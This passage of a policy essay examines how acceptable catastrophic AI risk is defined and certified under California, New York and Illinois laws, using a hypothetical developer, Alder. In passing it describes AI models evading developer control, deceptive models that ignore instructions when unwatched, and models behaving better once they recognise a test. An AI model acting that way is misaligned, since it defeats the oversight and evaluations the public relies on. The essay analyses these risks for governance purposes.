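The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a certain scale of harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy or damage more than $1 billion of property. A fall in share prices does not count. The model must also have done one of three things:

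- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the scale of harm and the three kinds of conduct as four separate alternatives, which makes the definition look much broader than it is. The statute requires both the harm and one of the kinds of conduct. The definition would not cover the hospital attacks that worry Alder, because a criminal directs them and each would kill about 10 patients. Even an attack that killed 100 patients would probably not count if a person directed it.

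The definition specifies which disasters count but not what probability of one is acceptable, so SB 53 contains no risk acceptance criterion. Large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, must write, implement and publish a framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the aim as transparency in how developers define and assess their thresholds. According to CalMatters, the framework must also explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards. A company could mention an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate there.

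Suppose Alder is large enough for these laws to apply. It estimates a 1% chance a year that its most capable model, acting without human direction, will attack a power grid and cause 200 deaths. Its framework accepts a risk of up to 2%. ONR's basic safety level for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more people is once in 100,000 years, so Alder's estimate is 1,000 times higher. California's attorney general could not object to the model's release on the ground that this risk is too high, because SB 53 does not prohibit unreasonable risks.

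She could act if the estimate rose to 2.5% and Alder released the model anyway, because Alder would have failed to comply with its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with up to 3% under the EU's AI Act. Alder could also avoid the breach by first raising its limit to 3%. It would then have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but nobody could veto the change.

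A developer also chooses which document counts as its framework under the law. Anthropic says it handles requirements such as SB 53's in separate compliance frameworks because it wants to keep its scaling policy focused on the worst risks. California therefore may not be able to enforce the promises in that policy. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the compliance framework is weaker and contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. SB 53 does require a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, but an accurate description may contain few commitments.

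### What New York removed from the RAISE Act

New York came closer to banning unreasonable risk. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. The law would not have set a numerical limit, but New York's attorney general could have argued in court that a 1% yearly chance of 200 deaths was unreasonable, even if Alder's framework allowed it. Alder's position would have been like that of a British employer under section 3 of the 1974 Act, although the employer has to prove its own case.

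Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to Davis Polk. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with one that omits the ban. The legislature's statement of intent still mentions developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but it explains the law's purpose and does not impose a duty.

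The amended RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and define catastrophic risk the same way. Alder will therefore be able to release its model in New York too when that state's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's act adds a supervisory office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The act also has a section on rulemaking authority, so the office may be able to ask developers for more. Its legal case for imposing a maximum level of risk would be weak, because the legislature had just removed a milder restriction. Specialised staff who read every developer's framework could at least notice when one company accepts ten times the risk of another.

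### Illinois' audits and California's register of auditors

Illinois has gone further in checking compliance. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The act's definitions are much the same as those in the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditor's access, the retention of records and the publication of results.

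Illinois, like California and New York, lets developers set their own thresholds. An Illinois auditor, like a certification auditor, could therefore fault Alder for ignoring its limit but not for setting it at 2%. The Illinois auditor's findings carry more force than an ISO certifier's because they are published, while a certifier's usually stay confidential. If the auditor reported that Alder met its limit, readers would at least learn what the limit was, provided Alder's framework stated it clearly.

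California considered the same requirement. The Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 describes yearly audits of each developer's compliance with its own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give enough auditors time to enter the business. The final law left out the audits. In September 2026 the state instead passed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A companion law, SB 813, covers outside organisations that check AI systems for compliance with state law.

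An earlier draft of AB 1405, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405*, prohibited conflicts of interest and required a state agency to handle reports of auditors' misconduct. These protections are useful, but similar ones in Gujarat did not stop auditors from being lenient to the plants that hired them, and in Illinois developers also hire their own auditors. AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not set an acceptable level of catastrophic risk.

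### The White House accord and evaluators inside the companies

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is not legally enforceable. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These resemble the requirements of a management-system standard, and a company could presumably satisfy them with any risk threshold it chose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the accord but warned that the public would be at risk if even one company abandoned its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

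Amodei had already promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. The news agency ANI reported that month, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the plan, which would give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI. InfoCom reports that evaluators with inside access were working with Anthropic by December.

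An embedded evaluator could notice problems that a yearly auditor would miss, such as company researchers using an untested model, but would still need the company's consent to be there. METR's November review depended on confidential data from Anthropic, which had the right to redact any of it from the published version. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to the review's conclusions. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of what might slow further acceleration, which outsiders would need to judge how soon the danger could grow.

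On 30 November, Amodei published proposals for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test advanced models, and regulators could block a release, or even internal training, if they judged the risk unacceptable, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors. States could adopt stricter rules, and developers would remain liable for harm even if they complied. Calvin had criticised an earlier draft bill from Anthropic for overriding much state law and making it very hard for the government to block a model, so the new proposals appear to give regulators more power than that draft did.

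Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. The company was therefore being more cautious than its own policy required, but it can end the pause when it chooses. It also planned to test a waiting period of only 14 days on itself.

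A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. Amodei considers a ban neither feasible nor desirable. His own proposal would let an American regulator reject a developer's judgement before release, which none of the three state laws allows. Congress would still have to decide whether the regulator should publish the level of risk it considers unacceptable, as ONR does, or judge each model individually.

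## What a certificate of acceptable catastrophic AI risk would have to show

If an American regulator gained the power to block a release, as Amodei proposes, developers would need a way to show that a model's risk was acceptable, such as a certificate from an outside assessor. The certificate's meaning would depend on the assessor's rules, and the same model could pass under one set of rules and fail under another.

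Alder estimates a 1% chance a year that its most capable model, acting without human direction, will attack a power grid and cause 200 deaths. Alder's own framework accepts up to 2%. Suppose a regulator has also set a limit of one in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 100 or more people, copying the British nuclear figure.

### Four certificates for one model

| Basis of the certificate | Wording | Result for Alder |
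|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Alder's AI management system, within its stated scope, conforms to the standard. | Granted |
| Alder's own framework | Alder followed its published framework when it released this model. | Granted |
| Safety case against the regulator's limit | The chance that this model, as released, causes an accident killing 100 or more people is below 1 in 100,000 a year. | Refused |
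| ALARP | Alder has adopted every safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. | Depends on the safeguards Alder rejected |

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires the least evidence about the model, because the auditor does not have to test it. Ziosi and colleagues add that the standard mainly addresses narrow AI systems and largely predates general-purpose ones. A grid operator could not learn the 1% or 2% figure from the certificate.

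To certify that Alder followed its own framework, an assessor needs the test results, the working behind the 1% estimate, and logs proving that Alder released the version it tested. She also needs the framework as it stood on the day of release, in case Alder has since changed it. The grid operator would learn much more from this certificate, provided it stated the 2% limit, but he would not learn whether that limit is too high.

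The safety case has to support a claim about the model's risk, and Alder's estimate is 1,000 times the regulator's limit. Alder would need much stronger safeguards, or good evidence that its estimate was far too high. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes technical evidence about what the model does, what happens inside it, and how the developer trained it. It also proposes looking at the developer's information security, safety culture and emergency plans.

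One test they propose uses a group of models that behave identically. Some follow instructions for the right reasons, while others would ignore instructions if they inferred that nobody was watching. The developer must identify the deceptive models by examining their internals. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings about models' internal mechanisms that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

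Even a successful safety case would not cover accidents that kill fewer than 100 people, or cheap improvements that Alder could still make once its risk is below the limit. Ziosi and colleagues also question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI. Engineers designed them for mature systems. A safety case also cannot rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, so it may create a false sense of safety.

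An ALARP certificate needs a list of the safeguards Alder considered and rejected, with their costs and benefits. Counting only deaths, Alder's model causes an expected

200 × 1% = 2 deaths a year,

which is worth £4 million a year at £2 million for each death prevented. A monitoring system that halved the risk would be worth £2 million a year. With the factor of ten that HSE's nuclear inspectors started from for high risks to the public, Alder would have to install the system unless it cost more than about £20 million a year.

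On the same reasoning, removing the whole risk by not releasing the model would justify a sacrifice of about £40 million a year. If the model earned a profit of £300 million, and lost profit counted as a cost, Alder could release it under ALARP alone. The certificate could then be accurate even though the yearly chance of 200 deaths was still 0.5%. British nuclear inspectors guard against this by also comparing the risk with a published upper level.

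### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The safety case and the ALARP demonstration both require an estimate of risk. Developers mostly avoid needing one by using capability thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares these with risk thresholds. A risk threshold might state that the chance of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

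Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, but they are only a proxy for it. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using a risk threshold to set the capability threshold. The developer chooses the maximum acceptable risk, models how the AI's capabilities could lead to harm, and finds the capability level at which the estimated risk exceeds that limit.

Suppose Alder's analysts estimate that a model that succeeds in 10% of simulated grid attacks would create a yearly risk of one in 200,000, and that a model that succeeds in 30% would create a risk of one in 50,000. If the limit is one in 100,000, Alder would set its capability threshold between 10% and 30%. Its engineers could then compare each new model's test score with that threshold without estimating the risk again.

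*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) links acceptable risk, model capability and safeguard strength, so that fixing any two determines the third. In its hypothetical example, a developer whose model scores 60% on a cybersecurity test must maintain a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. A developer that cannot achieve the required safeguards has to pause development.

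Koessler and colleagues see advantages in stating the risk explicitly. A developer can measure the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and so divide its safety budget between them consistently. A limit written in advance also makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the analysts found is acceptable. But the limit gives the developer a reason to produce a low estimate, which is easy when estimates are so uncertain. Koessler and colleagues therefore conclude that risk thresholds should for now inform decisions about AI models but not determine them.

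Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers were measuring "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to a baseline, against different baselines. One developer might compare its model with its own previous model, and another with a competitor's. Total risk can then grow without any single release looking dangerous. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases could multiply the original risk by about 2.6.

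Koessler and colleagues warned that if developers include their rivals' expected models in the baseline, each can behave recklessly because it assumes that the others will. A certificate that a model's marginal risk is acceptable would therefore need to state both the baseline and the total risk.

It is also unclear how to combine separate risks into one verdict. Ziosi and colleagues report that, in their frameworks, developers mostly judge each risk by itself and often don't address the total. Some industries accept an increase in one risk if risk elsewhere falls by at least as much. Under that rule, Alder could offset a higher chance of a grid attack by harming fewer users with bad medical advice, and the people near the grid might reasonably object.

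### Proposed limits

Few researchers have put a number on acceptable AI risk, and most of those numbers are meant as illustrations. Wasil and colleagues suggest a maximum probability of one in 100,000 for major security risks from biological weapons or cyberattacks and for widespread loss of control over AI systems, and one in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They give no time period, which matters because a developer that released six models a year could create six times as much risk if the limit applied to each model instead of each year.

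*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a much looser example, up to a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That harm is less severe than some on Wasil and colleagues' list, but an attack on a power grid could plausibly fall under both limits. Alder's 1% would easily meet the looser limit but fail the stricter one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) leaves some of its figures as "x%" and "y%". It recommends conservative thresholds because there are no reliable estimates of the risk.

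The proposals for human extinction differ even more:

- *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an economic analysis of advanced AI, finds a one-off risk of extinction acceptable only below 0.28%. If the risk instead continues and grows with consumption per person, it finds no acceptable level.
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, said in testimony in December 2025 that humanity would accept something closer to one in 100 million a year, as PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports. His comparison was with background risks such as asteroids.
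- *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which is not about AI, starts from a British rule for nuclear waste. It reads the rule as forbidding a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. The world's population is roughly a billion times larger, so the paper concludes that the acceptable risk of killing everyone is far below one in 10^15 a year.

Over a century, Russell's figure adds up to one in a million, 2,800 times stricter than the economists' cut-off. The gap comes largely from what each proposal compares the risk with, and more data about AI would not close it. The lowest figure is also too small for anyone to demonstrate for any complicated technology.

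Established regulators have not agreed on how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A government that wanted to copy another industry's limit would still have to decide which industry to follow.

Developers have not filled the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The paper criticised terms such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" as vague, and recommended a maximum risk for each area, ideally as a probability and a severity.

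### Estimates of the risk

Estimates of the size of the risk also vary widely. In a survey of 738 AI experts, cited in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Wasil and colleagues quote Amodei's 2023 estimate of 10% to 25% for a civilisation-scale catastrophe. These figures are opinions, with no calculation that an assessor could check. Asked whether a scientifically reliable percentage exists for extinction, Russell said it is very difficult to give one, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. An expert who believes the chance is 5% should still regard the risk as about 18 times the economists' cut-off.

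Researchers have made more progress with cyberattacks, because there are records of past attacks by criminals. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks the risk from each type of attack into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed, and how much harm a successful attack does. Experts then use an AI model's test scores to estimate how the model would change these factors.

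*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. If criminals made 10,000 attempts a year with a 2% success rate and $1 million of harm per success, the annual harm would be $200 million. If an AI model raised the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, the harm would be $360 million, so the model would add $160 million.

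Their real calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They compare the extra harm from a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a benchmark of $1 billion. They calculate that the developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would allow to stay below that benchmark. This implies that a public release would cause about $67 billion a year of extra harm. Because the result scales with the estimate of total cybercrime, the uncertainty in that estimate alone means the extra harm could range from about $13 billion to $134 billion.

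Anterola and colleagues stress that many of the other inputs are their own illustrative assumptions. They also acknowledge that the $1 billion in California's SB 53 refers to one incident, while their figure adds up a year of attacks, so thousands of thefts from small firms could exceed the benchmark without anything most people would call a catastrophe. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

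### What a clean record can prove

An assessor might hope to avoid these models by watching how the system performs. Suppose a system has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in any year, and the years are independent. The chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a record 5% of the time is called the 95% upper bound, and for large n it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that p is below one in 100,000, Alder would need

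n = 3 ÷ 0.00001 = 300,000

system-years without a failure.

Alder could run 300,000 copies of its model for a year. If none caused a catastrophe and the copies were independent, the upper bound on each copy's annual risk would be one in 100,000. But at that rate, 300,000 copies would cause about three catastrophes a year. The regulator's limit would have to cover the whole deployment, for which Alder would have only one year of evidence.

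Copies of a model are not independent, because they have the same parameters and so share the same flaws. A prompt that defeats the safeguards on one copy will probably work on every copy on the same day. If all the copies are treated as a single trial, a year without a catastrophe gives an upper bound of 95% on the annual probability of catastrophe (at 95% confidence), which is too high to be useful to a regulator.

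The same calculation applies in other industries. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* converts the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours into one per 114,155 plane-years. Proving from flights alone that an aircraft meets this limit would take about 340,000 plane-years without such a failure. Engineers can instead combine evidence about separate parts of the aircraft, as nuclear operators do with pumps and valves.

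Alder could try the same approach. It pessimistically assumes that the model will attempt one grid attack every year. If its monitoring misses at most one attempt in 1,000, and the grid's own defences fail against at most one in 100 of those, the yearly risk is

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000.

Alder could support the monitoring figure with 3,000 simulated attempts, all caught, and the grid figure with 300 attempts, all stopped, which would take a few weeks rather than 300,000 years.

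The multiplication is the weak point, because an attack sophisticated enough to get past the monitoring may also be more likely to beat the grid's defences. If the defences fail against half of such attacks, the risk rises to one in 2,000, which is 50 times the limit. Alder would have to test the defences specifically against attacks that had already got past the monitoring, and if the monitoring is good, Alder will have very few of them. Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the steps in a cyberattack in this way and accept that their model neglects some of the correlation between steps.

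The simulated attempts also have to resemble real ones. Wasil and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and a model that did so might behave better in the test than on a real grid. A certificate based on this kind of argument should therefore list the assumptions behind each number. The grid operator could at least check the assumptions about its own defences.

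### Who should choose the limit for AI

The best argument for letting developers decide how much risk is acceptable is that they know their models. They run the tests, see how customers use the product and notice new abilities first. But Koessler and colleagues point out that governments have information developers lack, including intelligence about who wants to attack and which targets are vulnerable. Neither side can estimate the risk of an attack on the power grid well without the other's information. And as in the Norwegian oil industry, knowing the size of a risk does not settle how much of it is acceptable.

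The pace of change is a more serious consideration. Anthropic published five versions of its scaling policy in 2026, while Norway's rule on acceptance criteria has hardly changed since 1991. A capability threshold written into law could be obsolete within months, whereas a limit on deaths should last much longer, because people do not become more willing to accept deaths as models improve. Koessler and colleagues similarly describe risk thresholds as future-proof. The state could therefore set the acceptable risk and leave developers to update the test scores that correspond to it.

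Risk estimates for the technology are poor, and numerical limits work badly where knowledge is weak, as the Norwegian debate showed. Defenders of developers' discretion can also argue from this that the technology is too new for anyone to set a number. But poor estimates are equally a problem for a limit that Alder sets for itself. They are a reason for larger safety margins and more cautious releases, whoever sets the limit.

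Companies sometimes add that they are in a race and cannot slow down. In response, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who developed early methods of judging acceptable nuclear risk during the arms race with the Soviet Union. It objects that AI safety frameworks have not answered the question "How safe is safe enough?" for the public. The comparison is imperfect because states controlled much of the nuclear industry, but it shows that rivalry and public limits on risk can coexist.

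The case for the state setting the criteria rests mainly on who would be hurt, since most victims of a grid attack would have no contract with Alder. Koessler and colleagues cite the Norwegian argument about companies that do not bear such losses, and conclude that regulators have better incentives and more legitimacy. Russell put the objection more strongly, warning that the companies are gambling recklessly, according to Bove's *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (2026).

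Common limits would also let outsiders compare developers. Anterola and colleagues compare three companies' wording on cyberattacks. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, Google DeepMind's threshold describes additional expected harm "at severe scale", and Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 without having set a threshold. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold.

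A state limit also has weaknesses. A government can set it too strictly and lose benefits, such as scientific advances, that do not appear in any company's revenue, or it may set it too loosely because it wants the industry to grow. A national limit also applies only within that country, while a model released abroad can attack a grid anywhere. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* sensibly argues that regulators should in principle set the limit through a democratic process, and that until they do, developers should publish their own and consult the public.

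### Mixed designs

Wasil and colleagues propose that the regulator choose the categories of risk and set a limit for each, and that the developer prove its risks are below those limits. This uses the developer's knowledge without letting it choose the standard it has to meet. The regulator needs enough experts to find errors in the proof, and Koessler and colleagues think the regulator may have to make its own risk estimates.

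An AI regulator also has to decide how to divide the permitted risk. If ten models each carry a risk of one in 100,000 a year, the public faces a combined risk of about one in 10,000. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The launch regulator later replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, according to Koessler and colleagues. An AI regulator could likewise set one limit for the industry, but it would have to divide it among competitors, each of which would want a larger share.

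**State approval of the developer's criteria.** Vinnem's proposal for Norwegian oil fields could work for AI. Alder would submit its 2% limit with its reasons, and the regulator could reject the limit before release. This suits a regulator that does not yet know what limit to publish, and companies could still propose different limits for unusual products. If the decisions stayed confidential, though, Alder might negotiate a limit that Birch never heard about. Publishing each approved limit would let outsiders object and gradually produce a common standard.

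Koessler and colleagues suggest a variation in which a company that exceeds a threshold must notify the regulator, which could then veto the release or order further tests. The threshold would only trigger the review, and an official would judge the case.

A certificate would have to show that the developer did not choose the assessor. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer selected and paid the nominally external assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Possible remedies they list include pooled funding, a legal right to publish critical findings, and rotating assessors from a regulator's list. Similar changes in Gujarat cut false pollution reports by 80%.

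AI assessors would also need access to the model's internals, because tests of its outputs alone miss some dangers. Developers worry that this access could lead to theft. Few organisations have the expertise and computers for the work, so a rotating list of assessors might contain only a handful of names.

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum standards that every developer would have to meet but could exceed. For cyberattacks, a developer would need extra safeguards once its model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network. Estimates of a model's success rate would be rough, since a model that succeeded twice in ten attempts could have a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

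They would apply the rule only if the lower end of that range is above zero. This is meant to stop one lucky run from deciding the matter, but a single success always meets the condition. A single success may still be a reasonable trigger, since it proves that the model can do the task. The developers would have to agree on how much computing each attempt may use, because models succeed more often with more computing. Outsiders could check such a floor today, but nobody could enforce it.

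A regulator could combine these designs by setting the limit, assigning the assessors and requiring developers to meet a shared minimum standard in the meantime. It is harder to settle what the regulator should do when a developer cannot show that it meets the limit. If the limit is one in 100,000, that may be every developer of a highly capable model. Under Wasil and colleagues' approach, the developer bears the burden of proof, so the model stays unreleased. Koessler and colleagues would let officials weigh the risk estimate with other evidence, because they do not trust the estimates enough to base the decision on them alone.

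British nuclear practice offers some guidance. ONR may tolerate old plants whose risk exceeds the basic safety level, but it does not extend this tolerance to new designs. An unreleased model is more like a new design, because its developer can still keep it off the market, although using it internally would carry risks too.
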